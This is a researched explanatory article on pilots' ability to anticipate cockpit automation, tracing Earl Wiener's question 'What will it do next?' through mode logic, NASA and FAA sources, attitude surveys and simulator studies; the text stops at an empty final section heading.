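# Wiener's question "What will it do next?": whether operators can anticipate automation in time

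## How does a pilot supervise an automated aircraft?

In the 1980s, the human factors researcher Earl Wiener (not Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics) studied airline pilots as they moved to cockpits where computers did much of the flying. Researchers credit him with three questions that these pilots asked about the machine: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? The last question matters to anyone who supervises automation, because they can prevent an unwanted action only if they anticipate it early enough to intervene. Whether pilots can do this depends first on the equipment in front of them.

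### The equipment

*Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2003 design standard, defines automation as a device or system doing on its own what a human used to do. On an airliner, several devices share this work. The flight director, a computer, works out how far the aircraft has to pitch or bank to reach the pilot's target, and the autopilot moves the control surfaces to follow its commands. The FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter mostly for pilots of light aircraft, compares the flight director to a brain and the autopilot's motors to muscle. Pilots can also fly by hand, following the flight director's guidance bars on the display.

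The autothrottle sets engine thrust. The flight management system (FMS) is the computer that stores the planned route and can steer the aircraft along it; it may also manage thrust and monitor fuel flow, according to the FAA's advisory circular for airlines, *Flightpath Management* (2022). For short-term instructions, pilots use the mode panel, a row of knobs and buttons. They turn a knob to set a target, such as a heading, altitude or rate of climb, and press a button to choose how the automation will pursue it. The result appears on the flight mode annunciator (FMA), a strip that usually runs across the top of the pilot's main display. It shows the status of the lateral, vertical and thrust modes, according to *Flight Mode Annunciator (FMA)* (2024) in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary.

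These devices affect one another. An aircraft can hold its speed by raising or lowering the nose, or by changing the thrust, and in its circular the FAA wants airlines to train pilots to recognise which method is in use. If the autopilot is using the nose to hold a rate of climb, speed has to be controlled with thrust. On a light aircraft without an autothrottle, the pilot has to do this. The FAA warns in its handbook that if a pilot selects a rate of climb the engine cannot sustain, the autopilot may keep raising the nose to hold that rate until the wing stalls.

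### Active modes, armed modes and indirect changes

A mode is a setting that determines which quantity the automation controls and what target it aims for. In heading mode, for example, the autopilot holds the heading set on the panel and ignores the route in the FMS. According to the FAA handbook, it will continue to do so "until fuel starvation". In a 2004 report quoted by AeroSafety World (2008), Boeing researchers counted about 25 modes on a typical transport aircraft and found that the rules behind some of them were complex enough to make the flight path difficult for pilots to anticipate.

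At any moment, some modes are active and control the aircraft, while others may be armed, which means they are on standby and take over when their condition is met. The strip usually distinguishes the two by colour. In *Flight Director Modes*, part of a manual from the avionics manufacturer Garmin, armed modes appear in white and active modes in green. When an armed mode becomes active automatically, its label moves to the active field and stays in reversed colours for ten seconds.

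Such a takeover is an indirect mode change, which the automation makes without a direct command from the pilot at that moment. Levelling off after a climb is an everyday example. The pilot sets the new altitude and selects a climb mode, and the altitude mode usually arms automatically. *TM 1-1510-225-10*, a US Army aircraft manual, describes what happens next. At a certain distance from the selected altitude, the system cancels the climb mode and switches to altitude capture, which gradually levels the aircraft off. When the aircraft reaches the altitude, the system switches from capture to altitude hold. The automation has then changed mode twice without further action by the pilot. Garmin's *Selected Altitude Capture Mode (ALTS)* describes the same sequence and adds that altitude hold arms as capture becomes active, so one armed mode replaces another on the strip.

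During an instrument landing, more of the sequence can happen without a direct command from the pilot. The glideslope is a radio beam that leads down to the runway, and the pilot generally cannot arm the glideslope mode directly. According to the FAA handbook, the mode arms itself when the equipment begins to sense the beam and becomes active when the aircraft meets it. It can generally become active only if the aircraft approaches the beam from below or is already on it. An aircraft that arrives above the beam may therefore fly on with the mode armed but never active. Other changes are side effects of the pilot's own commands. For example, some flight directors drop altitude hold when the pilot switches on the autopilot.

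In its handbook, the FAA presents armed modes as a remedy for forgetfulness, because a pilot who has armed the level-off doesn't have to remember to command it at the right moment. The FAA also warns that automatic changes make it harder to keep track of which modes are active and which will follow. Arming a mode therefore removes the need to act on time, but the pilot still has to know what the aircraft will do at that moment. An uneventful flight gives little sign of whether the pilot knows.

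### In, on and out of the loop

Human factors researchers call this way of working supervisory control, in which the operator instructs and monitors the automation and steps in when needed. Immanuel Barshi, who studies pilots and air traffic controllers at NASA and holds airline pilot ratings, calls it being "on the loop" in *In, on, and out of the loop*, published in EUROCONTROL's magazine for operational aviation staff (*HindSight 36*, 2024). In his account, people are in the loop when they control the machine directly, like a driver working a manual gearbox in heavy traffic. They are out of the loop when they have no control of it, or not even any feedback, as when someone sets a coffee maker's timer and goes to bed. Someone on the loop also has no direct control, but must make sure that the automation does what its designers built it to do and step in if it fails.

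Barshi then imagines having to supervise the coffee maker through the night. The machine would have to show its present state. Its supervisor would have to learn the sequence of states, when to expect the next transition and what might prevent it, and could then set an alarm to wake up just before each transition and confirm that it went right. He writes that the designers of flight management systems tried to do much the same for pilots, with the FMA showing the present state. Prediction is part of the job because supervisors who can recognise only the present state have to watch all the time.

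When an operator's prediction fails, the result may be what researchers call an automation surprise, in which the automation does something the operator did not expect or fails to do something they did. Barshi gives the example of a Boeing 747 that stayed in heading mode in 1983 when it should have switched to navigation.

Pilots supervise automation through small routines. NASA's *Flight Path Monitoring Good Bad Ugly*, a set of slides, breaks a change of heading into steps. The pilot flying acknowledges the controller's instruction, turns the heading knob, checks the marker for the new heading, selects heading mode, verifies the mode on the FMA and then watches the flight instruments to confirm that the aircraft turns. The other pilot reads the instruction back and monitors. The FAA's circular treats the pilot flying as in control of the aircraft whether the autopilot is on or off, and recommends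 checking the FMA after every selection on the mode panel. Britain's civil aviation regulator, the CAA, includes "predictive" monitoring among the five types that pilots should master, along with passive, active, periodic and mutual.

These routines can break down when there is most to supervise, and the FAA circular gives examples. Some airlines had pilots call out every mode change, which worked well until the workload rose and pilots dropped the calls. Another airline required an announcement to passengers when the aircraft passed 10,000 feet, just when new altitudes and radio frequencies were likely to come in. This distracted one pilot at a critical point, and the airline abolished the rule.

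Four properties of the automation also affect how hard it is to supervise. Authority is how much the automation may control, including whether it can override the operator. Autonomy is how far it can act and change its own configuration without new instructions. An autopilot that levels off by itself has some autonomy, since it changes modes without being told to, but its authority is limited as long as the pilot can disconnect it. Observability is how easily an operator can see what the automation is doing and is about to do. Directability is how easily the operator can redirect or stop it. The FAA design standard addresses much of this in different terms: automation should keep users informed of its mode and intent, behave predictably and allow manual override. It also should not be able to veto the user's actions, except when the user has too little time to decide.

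### An illustrative level-off

In this example with round numbers, a hypothetical aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute, or 50 feet a second, toward the altitude assigned by the controller. Vertical speed mode is active and altitude capture is armed. With 1,000 feet to go, the aircraft would reach the target in 20 seconds at this rate. If capture begins 600 feet below the target, the mode changes after the next 400 feet, which take 8 seconds.

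The climb slows from then on. If the rate falls evenly to zero, the aircraft averages 25 feet a second over the remaining 600 feet, which takes 24 seconds. It levels off 32 seconds after the 1,000-foot point, rather than the 20 seconds it would take at a constant rate.

To say at the 1,000-foot point what happens next, the pilot must know:

- the active mode, here vertical speed at 3,000 feet a minute;
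- the armed mode, here altitude capture;
- the target, which is the altitude set on the panel;
- the condition for the change, here a distance of 600 feet from the target;
- the effect of any new input before or during the change.

The flight mode annunciator (FMA) shows the active mode and any armed mode, which is one waiting to take over. The control panel shows the target. Pilots usually rely on training and memory to know what condition will trigger the armed mode and what a new input will do. The FMA shows the armed mode's name in white, but not how long until it takes over.

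The point at which capture begins may also vary with the rate of climb. If the designers want every level-off to have the same gentle vertical deceleration, the distance it takes grows with the square of the rate of climb. At 1,500 feet a minute, half the rate in the example, capture would begin 150 feet below the target instead of 600, and 34 seconds after the 1,000-foot point instead of 8. A pilot who has learned from slow climbs when to expect the change would expect it far too late in a fast one.

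An altitude alert does not remove this difficulty. On the aircraft described in *TM 1-1510-225-10*, a tone sounds within 1,000 feet of the selected altitude. In the example, such a tone would come 8 seconds before the mode change in the fast climb and 34 seconds before it in the slow climb, because the alert depends on altitude and has no fixed relation to the mode change. Pilots may also rely on the alert too much. In its handbook, the FAA cites incident reports in which pilots had stopped monitoring the altitude and just listened for the alert.

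According to the FAA handbook, any change the pilot makes during altitude capture usually cancels it, and the aircraft may then continue past the selected altitude. If this happens just as capture begins and the aircraft keeps climbing at 3,000 feet a minute, it passes its assigned altitude 12 seconds later. The handbook says the most common error in climbs and descents is failing to arm the altitude mode at all. In that case, the only clue on the strip is a missing label.

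The example shows how Wiener's questions differ. "What is it doing?" is about the present state. Four seconds after the 1,000-foot point, the aircraft is climbing in vertical speed mode, and the pilot can read this from the strip. "Why is it doing that?" is about the cause. The climb slows a few seconds later because a mode armed earlier took over when the aircraft came within 600 feet of its target.

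A pilot may well see what the aircraft is doing without knowing why. In *A Second Interview Excerpt*, from an interview by the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins, a pilot admits to receiving an instruction to climb, forgetting that the aircraft is in heading mode, and wondering thirty seconds later why it is not climbing. The pilot had pushed a knob to request a kind of climb that is available only while the automation is also following the programmed route. Pulling the knob would have started a climb in heading mode. The pilot found the explanation on the FMA, but only after half a minute, during which the aircraft in the example would have climbed 1,500 feet.

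A full answer to "What will it do next?" includes both the next change and when it will happen. Four seconds after the 1,000-foot point, the answer is that capture mode will replace vertical speed mode in another four seconds and the aircraft will begin to level off, provided nobody changes anything. Five seconds later, that answer is out of date because the mode has already changed.

Wiener's question also differs from asking what the pilot intends. The Flight Safety Foundation wants pilots to be able to say at any time what they planned for the aircraft to do next. The plan matches the aircraft's behaviour as long as the pilot is right about the modes. If the pilot plans to level off but forgot to arm the altitude mode, the aircraft will climb through the planned altitude, and reviewing the plan will not reveal the error. In the circular, the FAA includes a question closer to Wiener's in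 what training should cover: given certain circumstances, what will happen next? Those circumstances include every knob the pilot has turned since last answering the question, so the pilot has to work out the answer again after each turn.

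## Where did Wiener's question come from?

The question grew out of research that began with pressure from politicians. According to *Transition to Glass*, a NASA study of pilot training by Wiener, Chute and Moses (1999), two US Congress reports, in 1977 and 1980, identified automation as a safety problem for the coming decade. The politicians already saw the benefits of automation and wanted to know whether there was a "down side". People talked a lot about "the automation problem", but nobody would say with any certainty what it was. In 1979, NASA's Ames Research Center took on the job of finding out.

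### A doubt about automation

Wiener was then a professor in Miami and a visiting scientist at Ames, where Renwick Curry worked. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) reviewed accident and incident reports and drew on their interviews with crew members and airline managers. They found it "highly questionable" that giving a task to a machine always makes the whole system safer, and suspected that cockpits might already be too automated. But they did not oppose automation in general, and noted that far fewer aircraft had flown into terrain since the ground proximity warning system became mandatory in 1974, even though pilots complained about its false alarms.

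One of their cases is the 1979 crash of a Swift Aire Lines Nord 262, a twin-engine propeller aircraft. Shortly after takeoff from Los Angeles, an automatic device feathered the right propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the airflow. The device is meant to do this when an engine loses power, so that the crew won't shut down the wrong engine in a hurry. The right engine had not lost power, but a hydraulic hose in the sensing mechanism had broken. The feathering led the crew to make the mistake the device was meant to prevent. They shut down the left engine, which was still working, and the aircraft ditched in the Pacific with loss of life.

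In a less dramatic case, an aircraft that was steering itself along its route turned the wrong way over a checkpoint. The pilot noticed immediately but did not act until the aircraft had turned more than 45 degrees. Wiener and Curry could not tell how much of this to blame on faulty equipment, a wrong setting or a wrong expectation of what the equipment would do.

They also asked whether automation that is about to change its own configuration should make the change and inform the operator or wait until the operator agrees, and whether it should explain why. They left both questions open, but these are close to the later ones. Their first guideline is that operators should be able to interpret the automation easily, but its stated purpose is to help them detect and diagnose malfunctions. The later question about what the machine will do next applies equally when the machine is working properly.

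### What surprised the crews of new aircraft

Curry then studied what happened when three airlines introduced the Boeing 767. *The Introduction of New Cockpit Technology* (Curry, 1985) analyses 102 of the 104 questionnaires that pilots returned between February and July 1983. A NASA observer also attended the airlines' ground schools, interviewed about 20 pilots and 8 check pilots (who assess other pilots), and rode in the cockpit on about 40 normal airline flights.

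Over 86 per cent of the pilots enjoyed flying the aircraft more than older ones, and 79 per cent used its automatic devices a lot because they found them useful. The pilots were divided on whether automation reduced their overall workload, with 47 per cent agreeing and 36 per cent disagreeing.

About a quarter of the pilots reported that they had been confused, or had seen others confused, by the way the autothrottle and the autopilot work together. One was trying to lose altitude with the speed brakes, which add drag, when the autothrottle increased engine power. Others wrote that the aircraft had turned the wrong way at a waypoint or flown straight through a radio beam it should have followed. Pilots also reported mode changes the crew had not selected. One had seen the system switch three times from flight level change, a mode for climbs and descents, to vertical speed.

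Some of these surprises were easy to explain. When pilots tell the FMS to intercept a programmed course, the active waypoint has to be ahead of the aircraft. Several pilots had forgotten this, and the aircraft turned back toward a waypoint it had already passed. For many other reports, Curry could not tell whether the pilots had set up the system incorrectly, misunderstood it or encountered a malfunction. The pilot's prediction fails in all three cases, but better training would help only with the first two.

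The cockpit observations are stronger evidence because they do not depend on what pilots remembered or chose to report. On at least four flights, the aircraft levelled off at a low altitude and suddenly reduced thrust, even though the crew had already selected a higher altitude. Both pilots were surprised every time. The aircraft had presumably begun to capture the lower altitude before the crew selected the higher one, so the change came too late to prevent the level-off.

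The observer recorded at least six other instances in which the pilot flying responded to a surprise by changing modes or targets to correct the aircraft's behaviour. These changes either didn't help immediately or made matters worse. The more these pilots programmed, the less certain they seemed about what was going on. A few other pilots switched the autopilot off and flew by hand while they set it up again. Curry concluded that many pilots needed training to "turn it off" instead of trying to program their way out of trouble.

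One incident report shows how an unnoticed mode change can affect a pilot's judgement. The automation switched from flight level change to vertical speed without a command, and the aircraft lost airspeed. The warning system gave no alert until the wing reached its angle limits, when, in the pilot's words, "all hell broke loose". Even then, the pilot could think of several reasons why the airspeed indicator, which was correct, must be wrong. Curry attributes this to a human tendency to hold on to the previous explanation for the first few seconds.

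Curry limits these conclusions to the period when the aircraft was new, though operators of the Airbus A310 told him of very similar experiences. Wiener was also studying crews in transition to new aircraft, and published a field study of them in 1985. In *Cockpit Automation*, a paper for engineers, Wiener (1985) argued that the industry lacked a philosophy of automation. He thought the equipment's reliability might be part of the problem, because he doubted pilots could effectively monitor something so dependable. In 1980, he and Curry had expected moderately reliable equipment to be the most dangerous, because it would seem dependable and then fail when the crew had lost the habit of dealing with failures.

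### The Boeing 757 study and the wording of the questions

*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) is the work most often associated with the questions. A glass cockpit replaces many of the traditional dials with computer-driven colour screens. Over three years, Wiener studied Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines, focusing on training, errors, workload and attitudes to automation. The pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight. Air traffic control also limited how far they could use the aircraft's advanced features.

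It is less clear where the three questions first appeared. *Autopilot Tutor*, a paper about training software by Sherry, Feary and colleagues, credits them to Wiener's work of 1988, the year of his chapter "Cockpit automation". It puts prediction second: what is it doing now, what is it going to do next, and why is it doing that? Other researchers credit the 1989 report and put prediction last. A third version cites "Wiener and Curry, 1989" and adds a fourth question, "how did I get here?" Wiener and Curry's joint paper is from 1980 and the 1989 report is Wiener's alone, so this citation may have merged the two.

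None of these attributions includes a page number, so the original wording and year remain unconfirmed. In every version, pilots asked what the automation was doing and what it would do next.

Later authors differ on when pilots asked the questions. In some accounts, Wiener heard them while observing crews in the cockpit, and in others pilots used them to describe incidents. A pilot who wonders in flight what the aircraft will do next knows that they can't predict it and may still have time to check. A pilot who uses the same words afterwards may just be expressing frustration. The later authors also don't report how many pilots asked each question, so the list is a good summary of what puzzled pilots but doesn't show how often they were puzzled.

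### What the attitude surveys measured

Wiener's 757 study also included a survey in which pilots agreed or disagreed with 36 statements. At least one statement, about losing flying skills through too much automation, had already appeared in Curry's questionnaire. Hutchins, Holder and Hayward repeated part of the survey in the autumn of 1998 at another large US airline, among pilots who flew the 757 and the 767, which have almost identical cockpits (*Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, 1999). They used the 15 statements most closely related to the autopilot and its modes, reworded some slightly and added one about consulting the FMA. They sent out 2,909 questionnaires and received 562 usable replies, or 19 per cent.

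Pilots rated statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), with 3 as neutral. The table shows the results most relevant to Wiener's questions, with the statements shortened.

| Statement | Average, 1998 | Compared with Wiener's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Things still happen that surprise me | 3.37 | Slightly less agreement |
| There are modes and features I don't understand | 2.48 | More pilots strongly disagreed |
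| I always know which mode is active | 3.72 | Virtually identical |
| Automation helps me stay ahead of the airplane | 3.51 | More agreement |

In both surveys, answers about modes that pilots don't understand clustered around two peaks, which the average doesn't show. One group was confident that they understood the system, and another admitted that they did not.

Hutchins and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find so little change. Their pilots worked for a different airline and had much more experience on the aircraft, with a median of 2,570 hours compared with 1,100 in the second round of Wiener's survey. They were slightly more positive about automation overall, except that they were more likely than Wiener's pilots to feel like a "button pusher" and to say that setting up the automation took more time than flying by hand. Hutchins and colleagues suggest that these exceptions may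 be due to company policy, or to denser traffic that forced pilots to reprogram the FMS more often in flight.

Pilots with more hours in automated aircraft reported fewer surprises, fewer modes they did not understand and better knowledge of the active mode. Total flying hours showed no such pattern, which suggests that general flying experience does not make up for a lack of experience with the automation. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that pilots learn much of what they know about the automation after they leave the training centre. That is plausible, but they surveyed each pilot only once. Pilots who disliked the automation may also have moved to other aircraft, leaving a more contented group among those with many hours.

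The researchers also identified an attitude they call "magic", in which a pilot believes the automation works well but doesn't know why. It was more common among pilots with less experience of automated aircraft. A pilot with this attitude may be satisfied with the automation but unable to say what it will do next.

These surveys are hard to use as evidence about prediction, mainly because they measure how strongly pilots agreed with a statement, not how often they were surprised. The average of 3.37 for surprise may combine one pilot who agreed because of a single odd event last year with another who agreed because of something that happens every week. The survey also misses wrong predictions that pilots never noticed. None of the 16 statements requires a pilot to name the next mode, and "I always know what mode the autopilot is in" concerns only the present. Pilots who claimed to know the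 mode did tend to report fewer surprises, and this was the strongest negative relationship between any two statements, but both answers are the pilots' own opinions.

Pilots on average agreed with the added statement that they always consult the FMA (3.61), although several who said they did not always consult it wrote in the margin that they knew they should. Hutchins and colleagues had expected some pilots to report what they were supposed to do, and could not tell how many did.

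Pilots' attitudes to automation also depend on things that have little to do with the cockpit. For *Transition to Glass*, Wiener and colleagues followed pilots at Continental Airlines who were moving to the 757, most of them to their first glass cockpit. Of 150 volunteers, 99 completed all three questionnaires, the last about a year after they began flying the aircraft on the line. The pilots started with a much more positive attitude to automation than those in the earlier field studies. The researchers attributed this partly to automation having proved itself by then, and partly to the airline's recovery from bankruptcy and the popularity of the two managers in charge of the 757 programme. A manager's popularity may affect how pilots answer a survey, but it is unlikely to help them predict a mode change. To measure that ability, researchers had to put pilots in a simulator and ask them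 what would happen next.

### A longer list

By the late 1990s, David Woods and Nadine Sarter had collected more such remarks from pilots, instructors and others in the industry. Their 1998 paper, *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, lists eight questions and complaints, which they describe as extended from Wiener's 1989 report. They kept the questions about what the automation is doing and what it will do next, and put the "why" question in the past tense, as "Why did it do this?"

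The most telling addition is "How did I get into this mode?" A pilot who asks this has already missed the change and has to reconstruct it. Woods and Sarter explain that after a wrong input or an indirect mode change, the automation will do something different from what the crew thinks it is set up to do. The crew generally discovers this from the aircraft's behavior rather than from the displays, for example when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started down or climbs through its target altitude. By then, there may not be enough time to recover.

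According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, the crew has gaps in its understanding of how the automation works, and the displays give weak feedback about what the automation is doing and is going to do. More training would address only the gaps in understanding.

Other additions concern control, such as "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" A pilot may correctly predict an unwanted turn and still not know which button will prevent it. Two more concern attention. Pilots complained that changes "can creep in" unless they stare at the display, and that the machine interrupts them when they are busy. Woods and Sarter connect this with what Wiener called clumsy automation, which creates extra work when the crew has the least time for it. A pilot who is busy reprogramming a route also has less time to predict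 what the aircraft will do in the meantime. Woods later returned to the question with Sidney Dekker, in work on automation with more authority and autonomy.

### Wiener's remedies

Wiener listed his own remedies in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, his slides for a NASA conference, published in 1990. He began with basic human engineering, crew coordination training and more intelligent alerts, then added three more ambitious ideas: error-evident displays, predictive warning systems and intent-driven systems. The slides don't define these terms, but cases from his other work suggest how each might help.

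An error-evident display would make a mistake easy to see. Wiener and Curry describe a crew who entered their starting position as a northern latitude when they were in the southern hemisphere. Neither the crew nor the navigation system detected the error until after takeoff, and the aircraft had to turn back because the system could not be reset in flight. The error was only one wrong letter in the coordinates, but a map would have shown the aircraft on the wrong side of the equator.

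A predictive warning system would alert the crew to a problem before it occurs. One of Wiener's slides shows the warning "insufficient fuel", and a calculation in the 1980 paper could produce it. An aircraft is 100 miles from its destination, flies at 200 miles an hour and burns 100 gallons an hour. It needs 50 gallons to get there but has only 40, so the tanks will run dry after 24 minutes, 20 miles short of the destination. A system that does this calculation can warn the crew 24 minutes before the fuel runs out. If the crew has only a gauge showing 40 gallons, they must do the calculation themselves.

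An intent-driven system would presumably compare what the crew wants with what the automation is set to do. Wiener and colleagues reprint a pilot's report of a descent toward Cleveland in which such a comparison might have helped. The crew had to cross a point at 24,000 feet, but the pilot accidentally set 10,000 feet in the flight guidance system and started down. Both pilots were then looking down to program the FMS. When the controller asked for their altitude, they had descended through 22,000 feet, and they levelled off at 21,000. A computer that had the 24,000-foot restriction could have flagged the wrong setting immediately. But the crew was still entering that restriction, so the computer would have needed to get it from another source, such as a direct link to air traffic control.

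Predictive warnings and intent-driven systems both shift some of the prediction from the pilot to the machine. In 1980, Wiener and Curry had already noted that the logic of alarms "smart" enough to suppress false alerts and rank the others by urgency might become too complicated for pilots to check, and that pilots might then rely on it too much. A pilot who depends on a warning also has to know when it will not sound. The warning in Curry's incident report did not signal the change to vertical speed mode and sounded only when the aircraft had become dangerously slow.

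## Could pilots predict what the automation would do?

### Twenty pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator

Sarter and Woods (1993) examined this question in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. Twenty airline pilots each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator for the Boeing 737-300. Fourteen flew the aircraft in airline service and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on it and had no glass-cockpit hours. An instructor played both the second pilot and the air traffic controller, while an observer sat behind them, took notes and introduced failures.

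The researchers built the flight around problems they knew from an earlier survey and from watching pilots in training. Whenever the aircraft's behaviour was about to change, for example before a level-off, they asked which labels the pilot expected to see on the FMA. They asked other questions in quiet moments, without stopping the simulation, and told the pilots not to hurry.

Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with the routine tasks of changing the route, entering altitude restrictions or setting up an instrument approach. The pilots did much worse at predicting what the automation would do next, even during takeoff, which is part of every flight.

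During the takeoff roll, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward and the strip shows "N1", which means the autothrottle is controlling the levers and will set takeoff thrust. At 64 knots the label changes to "THR HOLD", and the pilot can then move the levers by hand. Five pilots expected both labels, 12 expected only one of them, and three could not predict either.

Pilots need to know how the autothrottle behaves if they have to abort a takeoff. Asked how they would do this at 40 knots, 16 pilots said they would pull the thrust levers back, reverse the thrust and brake. At that speed the autothrottle is still active and will push the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Four others disconnected it at once, but one of them just thought this was standard procedure and didn't know what would happen otherwise. Three of the 16 realised their omission when the researchers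 asked whether they would also disconnect the autothrottle. These three knew how it worked but had not applied that knowledge to the situation.

The table lists the questions that required pilots to foresee what the automation would do.

| What the pilot had to foresee | Pilots who did, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| The full sequence of mode labels during the takeoff roll | 1 |
| The autothrottle pushing the levers forward again after an abort at 40 knots | 3 |
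| The two main autothrottle labels during the takeoff roll | 5 |
| The height at which go-around mode becomes available | 5 |
| The switch to another mode if the selected rate of climb is too high | 9 |

Pilots use go-around mode to abandon a landing and climb away. On this aircraft it becomes available below 2,000 feet above the ground. Eight pilots knew that it depended on height but not which height, three thought it became available when the aircraft captured the glideslope, and four had no idea. The last row concerns an indirect mode change, the kind that had puzzled Curry's pilots. If the pilot selects an excessive rate of climb in vertical speed mode, the automation switches to level change mode to keep a safe airspeed. The nine pilots who knew this all had airline experience on the aircraft, and none of the six trainees knew it.

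A question about labels is a harsh test, because a pilot may know that the thrust will increase and still forget what the display calls it. One mistake in the simulator is more direct evidence, because the pilots who made it acted on a wrong prediction. To descend along the glideslope, the pilots had to set a lower altitude on the mode panel before engaging the approach mode. Eight of the 20 pilots, including five experienced ones, engaged the mode without doing so and were surprised when the aircraft did not start down.

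Pilots also had trouble predicting the effect of their own commands. Once the aircraft had captured both the glideslope and the localizer (the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline), the researchers asked the pilots how to get out of approach mode, as they might have to if a controller ordered a turn to avoid other traffic. Three pilots knew all three ways to do it, and seven knew none. Six pilots thought they could press the approach button again, which would have done nothing.

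Later in the approach, at about 3,000 feet, the researchers switched off the glideslope signal. The glideslope indicator and the flight director's guidance bars disappeared from the main display, and the aircraft continued down at its current rate. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. Only 54 per cent could say what the consequences would be, and 15 per cent knew how these would differ below 1,500 feet, where both autopilots disconnect. (A figure of 54 per cent is impossible with 20 pilots. Thirteen would fit, so some probably did not answer.)

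Most of these problems arose in situations that pilots rarely meet. Sarter and Woods chose such situations because a gap in a pilot's knowledge may stay hidden through years of normal flying. Their results therefore show what pilots didn't know about difficult situations, but not how often pilots would be wrong on an ordinary day.

### From the 737 to the Airbus A320

The researchers did not use a full-mission simulator, which adds motion and a view outside, for the 737 study because access was expensive and they didn't need these features. They did use full-mission simulation for their later study of the Airbus A320, *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000). They define mode awareness as knowing and understanding the current and future status and behaviour of the automation, so a pilot who reads every label correctly but cannot say what comes next lacks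 it. They also reject the idea that a lack of mode awareness is simply the pilot's problem. Woods and Sarter had written in 1998 that full-mission simulations gave direct evidence of performance problems, which they linked to both the design of the automation and the training of its users.

### Do pilots look at the annunciator?

A pilot may miss a mode change by not looking at the strip, or by looking but not understanding the label. To distinguish the two causes, researchers from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois, among them Randy Mumaw, Nadine Sarter and Christopher Wickens, recorded where pilots looked. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew a one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, then took a test on the automation (Mumaw, 2000, *What's it doing now?*).

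The researchers artificially changed an FMA label three times, twice for the vertical mode and once for the autothrottle, to see whether the pilot noticed. They also made the glideslope indication disappear, as in the 737 study. Using the eye recordings and the knowledge test together, they could distinguish a pilot who never looked at the label from one who looked but did not understand it. When Mumaw presented the work in February 2000, the team had data from all 20 pilots but was just beginning the analysis, so his slides contain no detection rates. He already thought monitoring was closely tied to knowledge, because pilots who know what the system is about to do also know where to look.

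Later research supports the distinction. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) cites several studies that identified "looking-but-not-seeing" as a precursor of automation surprise. An early example of this is the 737 pilots who stared at a display for minutes without noticing that the glideslope indicator was missing.

Pilots say they check the mode often, but less so after interruptions. Hemant Bhana surveyed about 275 pilots at one US airline for AeroSafety World (2010). 76 per cent said they deliberately monitored the mode at least 86 per cent of the time during manoeuvres such as starting a climb or levelling off. After an interruption, such as a problem in the cabin, only 20 per cent said they checked it that often, and 13 per cent did so at most 15 per cent of the time. Bhana attributes the difference to the airline's manual, which requires both pilots, in bold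 type, to verify the modes in all phases of flight but includes little about interruptions. Some pilots may also have reported what the manual requires rather than what they did, as Hutchins and colleagues suspected of the pilots they studied.

### Explaining a surprise

In a larger study, *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises* (2017), Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested 202 airline pilots' understanding with a questionnaire. It described events in which properly functioning automation did something unexpected, and the pilots had to say what might have caused each one. The researchers could use 178 of the questionnaires. All of these included the takeoff scenario below, and each of the other four scenarios appeared in 89.

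| Scenario | What the aircraft did | Pilots with only acceptable explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Localizer intercept | Flew through the beam after a sharp turn toward it | 83% |
| Altitude capture | Kept climbing after the pilot set a new, lower altitude | 49% |
| Takeoff | Flew straight on when the pilot selected a turn | 48% |
| Runway change | Kept its heading and did not join the new approach | 29% |
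| Programmed descent | Missed its altitude restrictions | 21% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 19 to 86 per cent, and other publications may repeat these figures. They appear to be numbers of pilots mistakenly given as percentages. Nineteen pilots explained the descent and 86 explained the takeoff, but the percentages range from 21 to 83. The researchers also accepted answers that named an accurate cause without describing how it produced the aircraft's behaviour, so the share of pilots with a complete explanation was probably lower.

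Mauro and colleagues attribute the differences to the complexity of the automation. The localizer scenario was easy because a pilot flying by hand faces the same problem: an aircraft that approaches the beam too fast and at too sharp an angle will overshoot it. The next two scenarios have no equivalent in manual flight. After takeoff, the autopilot will not turn below a certain altitude, which most aircraft neither display nor let the pilot adjust. In the altitude scenario, the system had already entered capture mode and no longer responded to the new altitude. Pilots have to remember such rules because little in the cockpit reminds them.

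The two hardest scenarios involve the FMS, where the pilot can't see the relevant data. Approach procedures are tied to a particular runway, so changing the runway may leave a gap in the programmed route. When the aircraft reaches the gap, it may continue on its last heading. If the pilot makes the change before a point that both approaches share, there is no gap. The same action can therefore succeed or fail for no reason the pilot can see. In the descent scenario, whether the aircraft can meet a restriction depends on its position, altitude, speed and energy. The computer works this out internally and does not always warn the pilot when the aircraft can't meet the restriction.

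This account is plausible, but the researchers had only five scenarios and ranked them by complexity when they discussed the results. The scenarios also differ in other ways, such as how often pilots encounter them. The instructions asked pilots to answer even if a scenario did not apply to their current aircraft type, so some may never have flown an aircraft that behaves as described.

Neither rank nor experience, whether measured in years of flying, flight hours or time in automated aircraft, predicted how well a pilot did. This is hard to reconcile with the survey by Hutchins and colleagues, in which pilots with more hours in automated aircraft reported fewer surprises and a better understanding of the modes. Experienced pilots may become more confident without learning how the automation works. They may also have fewer surprises because they learn which situations to avoid, even if they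 can't explain them. Pilots who rated the FMS as more predictable did give better explanations, so their sense of understanding it had some basis.

The percentages are evidence of how well pilots understood the automation, but only a rough guide to whether they could predict what it would do. Pilots answering the questionnaire knew that something had gone wrong, had the relevant conditions in front of them and had time to think. In flight, a pilot has to recognise these conditions among many others, before anything looks odd and while doing something else. Many who could explain the runway scenario on paper would presumably not have predicted it in flight. Conversely, a pilot who has learned to expect trouble after every late runway change can predict the problem without knowing that approaches start from runways.

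### How often surprises happen in service

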